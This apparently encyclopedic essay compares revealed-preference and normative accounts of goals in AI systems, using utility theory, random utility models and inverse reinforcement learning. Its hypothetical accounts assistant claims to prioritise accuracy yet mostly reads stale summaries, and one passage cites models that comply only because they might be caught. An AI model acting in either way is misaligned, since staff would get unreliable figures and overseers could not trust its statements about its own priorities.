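# Revealed-preference and normative accounts of the goals and values of AI systems

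## What does it mean to say that an AI system has goals or values?

People who build and study AI systems often say that a system has goals or values, for example that a chess program wants to win or that a chatbot cares about honesty. There are two competing accounts of what could make such a statement true. On the *revealed-preference account*, a system values whatever its choices favour, so a complete description of what it chooses and would choose settles what it values. On the *normative account*, to value something is to be committed to it, so a choice can go against the value and be a mistake. The philosopher Robert Brandom set out this contrast in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (2001), an essay about human reasoning that does not discuss computers.

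Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have renewed interest in the question. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) says it is still debated whether AI systems have values at all. It credits Mazeika and colleagues (2025) with showing that a utility function can model the preferences of language models, with a closer fit in larger ones. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the option an agent chooses is the one with the highest number. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, drawing on established social surveys, and defined a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" in its judgements. Although survey answers are words rather than choices between tasks, this definition is close to the revealed-preference account because it describes a regularity in what the model produces, without reference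 to what it ought to produce.

### The basic vocabulary

*Behaviour* is anything a system does, including a sneeze or a program crash. Brandom reserves *action* for behaviour that someone can sensibly ask the reasons for. If a woman closes a window, you can ask why, and she can answer that she wants the room to stay warm. Her answer names a *goal*, a state of affairs she is trying to bring about. Her action succeeds if the room stays warm and fails otherwise. *Values* rank goals. For Brandom, to say that there is better reason to close the window than to leave it open is to say something about the relative value of warmth and fresh air.

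A system makes a *choice* when it pursues one goal to the detriment of another. A *disposition* is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not it should. A chatbot can be disposed to refuse a certain request even if nobody ever makes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a *preference* as a subjective evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and it ranks one thing against another, unlike the claim that X is good. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three readings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. For example, a person can judge that salad is the better lunch, like chips more, and be disposed to order whatever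 comes first on the menu. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that AI researchers tend to use the single label "reward" for preferences, goals, intents, desires and values. Reward is the numerical score that a training procedure teaches a system to maximise.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to an agent only because of what it chooses or is disposed to choose. Brandom calls this a "behavioural preference". A *stated preference* is what an agent says it prefers, when saying so does not itself make the choice. Telling a friend that you prefer salad states a preference, but ordering the salad makes a choice. Brandom also uses the term *attitudinal preferences*, which he takes from his reading of the philosopher David Gauthier, for preferences that an agent expresses in words, whether or not its choices match.

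A *norm* is a standard by which an act can be correct or incorrect, regardless of what anyone does. Bishops in chess must move diagonally, so moving one sideways is illegal no matter how often a player does it. *Normative vocabulary* consists of words used to say how things should go, such as "ought", "correct", "committed" and "entitled". A *commitment* is a standing that binds an agent to act or reason in a certain way and lets others hold the agent to it. An *entitlement* is the standing of having adequate reason or authority for a commitment. Someone who promises to lend you his neighbour's car without asking the neighbour has a commitment but no entitlement to it.

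Engineers use "commitment" differently from Brandom. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a "commitment structure" with a target, a priority, conditions for persisting and ending, and a set of permissible behaviours. A programmer can store a record like that in memory, and anyone who reads it can better predict what the program will keep trying to do. Brandom's sense of the word raises the further question of whether the program does something *wrong* if it drops the target early.

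### What agents do choose and what they ought to choose

Brandom starts from a problem that early modern physics posed for philosophers. The world as Galileo, Descartes and Newton described it contains no values, so nothing in that description is a reason for doing one thing rather than another. The characteristic Enlightenment reply was that people bring values into the world through their practices and attitudes. Brandom's divide is between theories that accept this reply but disagree about how to describe the valuing.

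One approach describes valuing in entirely non-normative terms, by looking at what agents in fact choose. On this view, an agent values one end more than another if it pursues the first at the expense of the second, so we can learn what it values by observing its trade-offs. Brandom sees the economic theory of rational choice as a culmination of this tradition. If an agent's choices are consistent in the right way, a utility function can represent them, and the theorist can identify value with utility. Because choices also depend on beliefs, a commuter who waits on a platform for a cancelled train has not revealed a preference for waiting there. Rational choice theory accounts for this by including the agent's own probability estimates.

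Other theorists insist that a description of valuing needs words such as "ought" from the start. They distinguish causes from justifications, since an inclination can cause a choice without giving a reason for it. Brandom recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that someone who explains an action by saying "I just wanted to" has not offered a reason. On this view, the reason comes from the agent's *endorsement* of an end, which means taking the end to be one that the agent ought to pursue. Brandom calls the position "minimal kantianism" because it adopts Immanuel Kant's idea that a rational agent acts on what it acknowledges as binding, without requiring his supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative.

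The "ought" here need not be a moral one. A burglar who has agreed to split the takings evenly, for example, is committed to doing so. Brandom sets aside which commitments an agent has good reason to take on, and he notes that economists treat preferences the same way, in that agents may just find themselves with either. The two accounts disagree about what it takes for an AI system to have values, and neither settles whether those values are good.

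It is unclear how many economists hold the revealed-preference account in its strict form. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him and tend to think of preferences as psychological. Dietrich and List (2012), however, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, consider behaviourism, the view that preferences only redescribe behaviour, still influential in economics. They argue instead for *mentalism*, which treats preferences as real phenomena behind choices, comparable to electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both views and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes.

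These are alternatives to inferring preferences directly from choices, but they do not by themselves lead to Brandom's position. If researchers found an inner state that explains why a model picks quick tasks, they could describe it fully without the word "ought", so an account of a model's goals can appeal to inner states and still be descriptive rather than normative.

### A measure of preference and a standard for preference

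Gauthier addressed the disagreement in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He took the value that rational agents maximise to be a measure of their preferences, and rejected the idea that it is "not a measure of but a standard for preference".

Value can be treated as only a measure of an agent's preferences, or also as a standard for them. The difference matters when the agent's choices stop matching the values that a theorist has assigned to it. If value is only a measure, the theorist has to revise the assignment or attribute the mismatch to noise or false belief. Similarly, if a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms for a person who weighs 80, the scale is wrong. If value is also a standard, as Brandom's minimal kantian holds, the assignment may be right and the choices wrong. In the same way, if a lift's limit is 600 kilograms and its passengers weigh 700, the load has to change rather than the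 limit.

Rational choice theory is used both to explain behaviour and to advise people. Economists would like one notion of preference to serve both purposes, and Morris and Ripstein explain why this is difficult in *Practical Reason and Preference*, their introduction to a volume of essays on Gauthier. To explain behaviour, the theorist assumes that agents are rational and infers their preferences from their choices. To give advice, the theorist starts from the preferences and asks what reason demands, without assuming that the agent will comply. But if choices define preferences, nobody can ever choose against a preference, so there is nothing for advice to correct. Gauthier responded by counting what people say, as well as what they choose, as evidence of what they prefer. Brandom argues that this step commits Gauthier to more of the normative account than he wanted.

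### The accuracy-and-speed assistant

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to answer questions about its accounts. For each question, the assistant can either check the original invoices, which takes ten minutes and almost always yields the right figure, or read a summary, which takes ten seconds and is sometimes out of date. When staff ask about its priorities, the assistant says it puts accuracy before speed. Over the next 100 questions, it reads the summary 80 times.

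From the same 100 picks and the same statement about accuracy, one employee concludes that the assistant values speed, while a colleague concludes that it values accuracy but fails to live up to that value. These are different claims, and different things would prove each one wrong.

The claim that the assistant values speed describes a pattern in its choices, and a closer look at those choices could refute it. Perhaps the assistant reads the summary only when the summary is fresh, and goes to the invoices whenever the two might differ. Its choices would then fit a preference for accuracy, with speed only breaking ties. The claim that the assistant fails to live up to its value depends on more than a pattern. The assistant must have been committed to accuracy at the time, and its choices must have fallen short of that commitment. This claim would be false if the assistant's statement committed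 it to nothing, just as a recorded announcement commits the loudspeaker to nothing. It would also be false if the commitment allowed for exceptions and the firm had asked for quick answers that week.

Another assistant could make the same 100 picks but tell staff that it puts speed first. If "it values speed" is read as a claim about choices, it is equally true of both assistants. But only the one that said it valued accuracy could be failing to live up to its value.

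The two accounts also differ on how to fix the mismatch between what the assistant says and what it chooses. The firm could remove the mismatch by retraining the assistant either to check the invoices or to say that it puts speed first. On the normative account, though, only checking the invoices would live up to the original commitment, because changing the statement would replace that commitment with a new one.

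None of this refutes the revealed-preference account. Its defender can accept every observation and say that the assistant has one disposition to produce a certain sentence and another to pick quick tasks, and that the two diverge. She need not accept that the picks, besides being disliked by the staff, are *incorrect* by the assistant's own standard. Brandom discusses a human parallel, the smoker who insists that he prefers health but keeps smoking. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will, which means acting against what one says and accepts one has most reason to do. Whether the assistant is akratic, or merely produces sentences that don't match its picks, depends on whether its sentences can commit it to anything.

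### What people use goal attributions for

People attribute goals to AI systems for several purposes, and an account that serves one purpose well may serve another badly. (Usefulness does not by itself settle what makes an attribution true.)

The most familiar purpose of attributing goals to a system is to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which for some systems gives the best predictions and explanations. For example, an employee can best predict how soon the assistant will answer by assuming that it values speed, while relying on its professed concern for accuracy would mislead him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the intentional stance in connection with current AI and cautions that people readily see agency even in simple non-human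 stimuli, so an attribution may depend more on the observer than on the system.

Developers also rely on goal attributions in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a score learned from their comparisons guides the model's further training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such methods assume a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. Researchers then typically describe a system that has learned the wrong goal as one whose learned utility function differs from the intended one. This description gives engineers something to compute, but they also have to decide what the system should do. For that decision, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend normative standards suited to the system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Such a standard can apply to the accounts assistant whether or not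 the assistant has commitments of its own.

Some writers would hold AI systems to a standard without relying on the normative account, although saying that a system did something wrong seems to call for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, considers the objection that penalties cannot work on something without fears or desires. It replies that AI agents are goal-oriented in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and that it uses words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense". *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that, under current methods of reinforcement learning, no behavioural evidence can distinguish a model that complies with a norm for its own sake from one that complies because it might be caught. It considers the demand for genuine compliance misplaced and proposes building the reasons for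 compliance into the system's architecture, where people can check and contest them. For the firm, that would mean adding a compulsory invoice check, whether or not the assistant really cares.

Finally, some researchers attribute desires to AI systems to ask whether those systems could fare well or badly. Preferences matter to that question because preferentialism, a family of philosophical views, holds that satisfying preferences is what ultimately has value, though few of these views count every preference. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines whether language agents, programs that combine a language model with components such as a memory, have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists, who take these states to consist in dispositions, ask whether the agent's verbal and non-verbal dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. In the accounts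 assistant, the two kinds of disposition conflict, so anyone who wanted to treat it well by giving it what it prefers would have to decide whether to give it the invoices or the summary.

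## When can choices be represented by a utility function?

On the revealed-preference account, an observer who knew everything an agent would choose could work out what it values, usually by finding a utility function that fits the choices. But no utility function fits some patterns of choice. Economists have proved which consistency conditions purchases and choices between gambles must meet for one to exist, and statisticians have added models for agents that choose differently on different occasions.

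In the simplest case, where the menu of options is finite, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they are *complete* and *transitive*. Complete means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C. One such utility function assigns each option the number of options on the menu, including itself, that rank no higher than it does. If someone prefers salad to soup and soup to chips, then salad gets 3, soup gets 2 and chips get 1. The numbers 300, 2 and −5 would represent the same preferences, because only the order matters.

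Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can give the chosen option the higher number every time, because the first two choices require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) and the third requires u(C) > u(A). An observer could give all three options the same number and treat every pick as a way of breaking a tie, but that function would fit any other set of picks equally well.

A cycle can also be expensive. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that if a language model trades on someone's behalf and its choices cycle, a counterparty can keep extracting money. An agent that holds A pays a penny to swap it for C, another penny to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now holds what it started with and is three pennies poorer. (This assumes that the agent will pay for each swap and doesn't see where the swaps are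 heading.)

### Purchases

Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal was about shoppers' purchases rather than choices from menus. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, mainly because economists thought nobody could measure it. He looked for restrictions on observable purchases that could replace it. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she buys. Samuelson's *weak axiom* is that a shopper who buys X when she could have afforded a different bundle Y never buys Y when she could have afforded X.

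As an example, let a bundle be some kilos of rice and some kilos of beans, so that (2,4) is two kilos of rice and four of beans. Prices of (1,2) mean that rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £2. The two bundles (2,4) and (4,2) then cost the following:

| | At prices (1,2) | At prices (2,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of (2,4) | £10 | £8 |
| Cost of (4,2) | £8 | £10 |

Suppose an agent buys (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1). The first time, it spends £10 on (2,4) when (4,2) would have cost £8, so it reveals a preference for (2,4). The second time, it spends £10 on (4,2) when (2,4) would have cost £8, so it reveals the opposite preference. The two purchases violate the weak axiom.

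If we swap the purchases, the contradiction goes away. The agent now spends £8 on (4,2) at the first prices, when (2,4) would have cost £10. It may have had only £8, so we can't infer from this purchase whether it prefers (4,2) to (2,4). The same is true of the second purchase. A utility function that multiplies the kilos of rice by the kilos of beans fits both choices, because each bundle scores 8 and nothing else the agent could have bought for £8 scores higher.

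The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that choices without such reversals can still fail to fit a single ordering, as when purchases of three bundles form a cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap by extending the ban on reversals to chains of purchases, a condition now known as the strong axiom. Beck credits him with showing that restrictions on purchases could reproduce everything the theory of ordered preferences implied about demand. The revealed-preference programme, originally meant to eliminate utility, thus provided tools for deriving it from choices.

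The strong axiom is a little too strict, because it doesn't allow for ties. An agent indifferent between two equally priced bundles might buy one today and the other tomorrow, which the *generalised axiom* permits. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from X to Y, where at each step the agent could have afforded the next bundle. The axiom requires that when the agent bought Y, X was not strictly cheaper than Y. If X had been cheaper, the agent could have bought X plus something extra. An agent that always wants more would then have to rank Y strictly above X, although the chain implies that it ranks X at least as high as Y.

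In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases fits a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if the list contains no revealed-preference cycle with a strict step (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). "Increasing" means that more goods give more utility.

Afriat's method also constructs the function. For each purchase t, look for a utility level U_t and a positive number λ_t, which is roughly the value of an extra pound at the time. For every other purchase s, these numbers must satisfy:

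U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − what the agent paid in purchase t)

In the contradictory example, the other bundle was £2 cheaper each time, so we need U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2, which is impossible because each level would have to be lower than the other. After the swap, the other bundle costs £2 more each time, and U_1 = U_2 = 0 with λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 satisfies both inequalities. Afriat's recipe then gives a bundle of x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans a utility equal to the smaller of x + 2y − 8 and 2x + y − 8. Both purchased bundles score 0, and nothing else the agent could have bought for £8 at the prices it faced scores higher.

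The theorem assumes that more is better. Without this assumption, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. The theorem also assumes one utility function for the whole period. The contradictory shopper's tastes could have been orderly on each day but changed overnight.

### Gambles

Nothing so far gives any meaning to the size of a gap between two utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944 by considering preferences between gambles with known probabilities. Their theorem needs completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles, and two further conditions:

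- *Continuity*: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if an agent prefers gamble L to gamble M, it still prefers L after a coin toss makes both less likely in the same way. For example, it prefers "L on heads, N on tails" to "M on heads, N on tails", whatever N is. The same holds for a coin with any bias, as long as heads is possible.

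An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximised *expected utility*, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility meets the four conditions.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Bath, and Bath to staying at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain week in Bath and a gamble with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, then Bath has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since we could multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and predict the same choices. Temperature scales work the same way. If one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, but 20°C isn't "twice as hot"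 as 10°C, since those temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Dietrich and List note that most economists would consider it meaningless to say that one situation has twice the utility of another for an agent. They would expect problems only if someone used the numbers to measure satisfaction or to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. The 0.7 also reflects both how much she likes Bath and how she feels about risk, and the theorem doesn't separate the two.

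Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later derived the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. This lets the revealed-preference account cover the commuter on the platform.

### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

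Taken strictly, the conditions above fail as soon as an agent chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. People do this, and so do language models, which often answer the same question differently when asked twice. A random utility model treats such variation as noise around a fixed set of utilities. The one that AI researchers often use is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

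P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(u_B − u_A))

If the utilities are equal, the agent chooses each option half the time. As u_A rises above u_B, the probability of choosing A approaches 1. The odds of A over B are exp(u_A − u_B), so adding two utility gaps multiplies the corresponding odds.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. In a logit model, these odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2 × ln 3, or about 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if it has never faced that choice. This prediction can be tested. If the agent chose A over C only 60% of the time, no utilities in the model could reproduce all three percentages.

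The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with noise that follows a normal distribution. In its simplest version, every option has the same amount of noise. Choosing A over B 75% of the time then corresponds to a gap of about 0.67 standard deviations. If the agent also chooses B over C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.35, and the model predicts that the agent will choose A over C about 91% of the time. The two models make similar predictions at these percentages, but they diverge when choices are nearly certain. If the agent chooses A over B and B over C each 95% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that it will choose C over A about once in 360 trials, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 2,000.

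At each step, a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a rule called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model, in which the logits are the utilities and a setting called temperature sets the amount of noise. If a researcher asks a model to answer "A" or "B" with a single token, the relative chances of the two answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the gap in logits divided by the temperature. An economist has to estimate people's utilities from many choices, but can read an open model's logits directly.

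The proof concerns one prompt at a time, so it does not show that every language model has stable preferences. It does not guarantee that the gap between two options stays the same when the researcher lists them in another order or adds a third. Buchanan and Foster test this, and in their experiments such changes could shift the gap.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a set of choices produces utilities whether or not the choices are consistent. For example, an agent might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. With equal numbers of trials for each pair, the best fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. This suggests that the agent is indifferent, although it has a clear tendency in each comparison. Only comparing the predictions with the actual choices would reveal the problem.

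The accounts assistant described earlier read the summary 80 times out of 100 and checked the invoices the other 20. In a Bradley-Terry model, this gives odds of 4 to 1 and a utility gap of about 1.39 in favour of the summary, and the invoice checks count as noise. But if the assistant checked the invoices exactly when the summary was out of date, its choices contained no noise, and the model was wrong because its options did not distinguish current summaries from outdated ones.

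In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two options' utilities measures how reliably an agent chooses one over the other, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory it reflects how much risk the agent would take to get the better one. Offered £10 or £9.99, nearly everyone takes the £10 every time, so the Bradley-Terry gap is very large. But hardly anyone would run a serious risk of getting nothing to gain the extra penny, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern gap is tiny.

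### What does the function describe?

The theorems are compatible with both behaviourism, the view that the utility function only summarises an agent's choices, and mentalism, the view that it describes something in the agent that produces those choices.

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known recent defence of behaviourism. Dietrich and List attribute three claims to Gul and Pesendorfer: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. Gul and Pesendorfer's best argument is that if "prefers" in economics is just a technical term for a pattern of choice, a brain scan can't show that an economist has the preferences wrong, because the scan measures something else. Even a critical commentary on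 Econlib (2006) accepted as "perfectly sensible" the underlying point that results about one subject can't contradict results about another.

This argument works only if economists use the word that way. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that they don't, since standard economics contains claims that no choice procedure could reveal and already draws on evidence other than choices. Dietrich and List add that in any science, the evidence for a theory can differ from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived.

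The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a mentalist, takes a preference to be a *total comparative evaluation*, a ranking that reflects everything the agent considers relevant. His best argument is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the agent's beliefs, as in the commuter example. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what he eats next. Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter cares who wins the election but chooses only how to mark her own ballot, and her preference about the winner explains that choice.

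Dietrich and List's main argument is more general. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories require exist, even if nobody can observe them directly. The best theories of decision-making require states that play the role of beliefs and preferences, so economists should accept, at least provisionally, that such states exist. On this view, called *functionalism*, a state is a preference because of its role in motivating action, which does not rule out preferences in machines. But *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist claims about preferences amount to no more than claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, functionalists and behaviourists disagree about less than they think.

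Much of the remaining dispute concerns how to describe an agent's options. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, since he takes medium over small and then small over medium. But his choices are consistent if we also describe each apple by whether it is the largest on offer, since he avoids the largest both times. However, an observer who can redescribe options at will can make any choices look consistent. Even the cycle from A to B to C disappears if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different options. The consistency conditions therefore can't rule out any choices until someone specifies which descriptions are allowed.

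Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the observer needs to know some of the agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, she requires the description to fit what the agent believes about its options and to include any feature the agent perceives that would change its choice. Sam's option is therefore described as "a spoonful of avocado", and his choice reveals no taste for wasabi. The observer needs no theory of what motivates him. But an agent can notice which alternatives are on offer and respond to them, so the second condition could also explain away some cyclic choices.

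The best argument for Thoma's position is its generality. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and researchers have also successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, one theory covers every consistent chooser, whatever goes on inside it. A researcher could fit a utility function to a language model without first deciding whether it has a mind. Thoma also doubts that people have the mental states that mentalism requires. Someone who drinks coffee most mornings, but tea before an important meeting, has consistent preferences only over very specific options, such as "coffee on a morning without an important meeting". But on an ordinary morning she just wants coffee and doesn't think about meetings at all.

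Beck replies that functionalism is equally general, because very different mechanisms can play the same role. He also asks why a feature such as an important meeting belongs in the description of the options. The obvious answer is that the agent's motives are sensitive to it, but then Thoma's observer relies on information about motives. I think this objection defeats the claim that the observer needs no such information at all. Thoma's approach still has a practical advantage, since an observer can often find out that a feature changes a choice without knowing why.

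Another objection is that a pattern of choice can't explain the choices that make it up. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed-preference theorists should reject. She recommends a unificationist view instead, on which a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns, as a single utility function does when it covers thousands of choices.

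Beck thinks this gives up something valuable, and uses the coffee drinker as an example. Suppose an observer sees her only on mornings without an important meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice on record, so it summarises those choices adequately. But it is false as a claim about what produces them, because the same mechanism would have led her to choose tea before an important meeting. A behaviourist who counts what she *would* choose, as well as what she has chosen, can also call the function false. However, he must then say what she would do on mornings he has never observed, and the choices on record fit more than one answer.

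## Can the same choices fit different goals?

The coffee drinker's recorded choices did not show what she would do on other mornings. Suppose an observer knew what an agent would do in every situation it could face. AI researchers call this complete rule for acting the agent's *policy*. Even a policy, which covers all of the agent's dispositions to act, fits many different goals.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

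Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that makes any policy optimal. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

If a utility function gives 1 to each action that a policy prescribes and 0 to every other action, an agent that follows the policy maximises its utility. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a function that gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to everything else, although it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything. The same method works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

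This doesn't contradict the earlier result about cycles of choices. That result concerned functions that give each option a single number, while Shah's function scores each action based on the whole history. The agent that pays three pennies to end up where it started gets the highest possible score under Shah's function.

Shah's own concern is AI safety. Some people argue that a very capable AI system will look like a maximiser of expected utility and must therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. He replies that looking like a maximiser is no evidence of having a goal, because everything looks like one. (He does expect a system with an explicitly programmed utility function to pursue goals in most cases, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.)

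The same point creates a problem for the revealed-preference account. If a system had values whenever some utility function fit its choices, the twitching robot would value twitching. The account needs a way to separate informative utility functions from trivial ones.

### Goals that help with prediction

A common answer is that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so lets us predict its behaviour better, or describe it more briefly, than we could without mentioning goals. Shah's function fails this test because it contains the whole policy, so you would need to know everything the robot does before you could write the function down.

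Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this answer into a calculation. A *device* description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs, while an *agent* description names something the system optimises. They illustrate the difference with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

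Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal odds at the start, then compare how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Their test world is a grid with a moving triangle and four coloured balloons, each of which is a candidate goal. Under the device rules, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the contents of the square ahead.

Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes ten more steps right across empty squares. The red balloon is further along the same row, and the other three are behind the triangle. If the triangle wants the red balloon and makes errors at some unknown rate, the formula gives these ten steps a probability of 1/11. Dividing by the four possible goals leaves 1/44. The device rules give the same steps a probability of 1/286, because they start with no information about which of four moves comes next. The odds that the triangle is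 an agent are therefore 286 to 44, or a probability of about 87%.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Giving each direction a probability of 1/2 scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese, and choosing the level of reliability that best fits its behaviour, scores −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

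MacDermott and colleagues can avoid Shah's problem by measuring goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the actions themselves could be the goal, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, given a flexible enough set of utility functions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

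This deals with the twitching robot, but it doesn't single out one goal. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, because consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler measure.

In a small grid world, they also widened the target from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy each time. The best policy headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone and less so at the whole target that the reward covered. The goal that best predicts a policy can thus be narrower than the goal that produced it.

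### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and looks for the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), pointed out that many rewards make the same policy optimal, including a constant one. If every step pays r, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, then every policy earns

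r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, its total discounted reward is 10 whether it delivers parcels or sits in a corner. A constant reward is therefore consistent with both behaviours. Ng and Russell proposed looking for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant reward, but the reward with the widest margin may still not be the true one.

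Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a door at the end of a corridor. Under a second reward, it gets 4 points for entering the corridor, loses 4 if it goes back out, and gets 6 at the door. If we ignore the discount γ, both rewards give the robot a total of 10 for reaching the door and nothing for wandering in and out of the corridor. The best policy is the same under both, so watching the robot can't show whether it values being in the corridor for its own sake. This change to a reward is called *potential shaping*. In general, it assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. In this example, Φ is 4 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere.

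*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity would remain if an observer had unlimited data of various kinds. None of these kinds of data can determine the rewards for steps that can't happen. The table lists some of what else remains undetermined.

| Data | What else stays open about the reward |
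| --- | --- |
| The policy of an agent that takes only the best actions, and all of them where there are ties | Anything that leaves the best actions the same |
| The policy of an agent that makes costly errors less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how the reward is divided among chance outcomes |
| Error-prone comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

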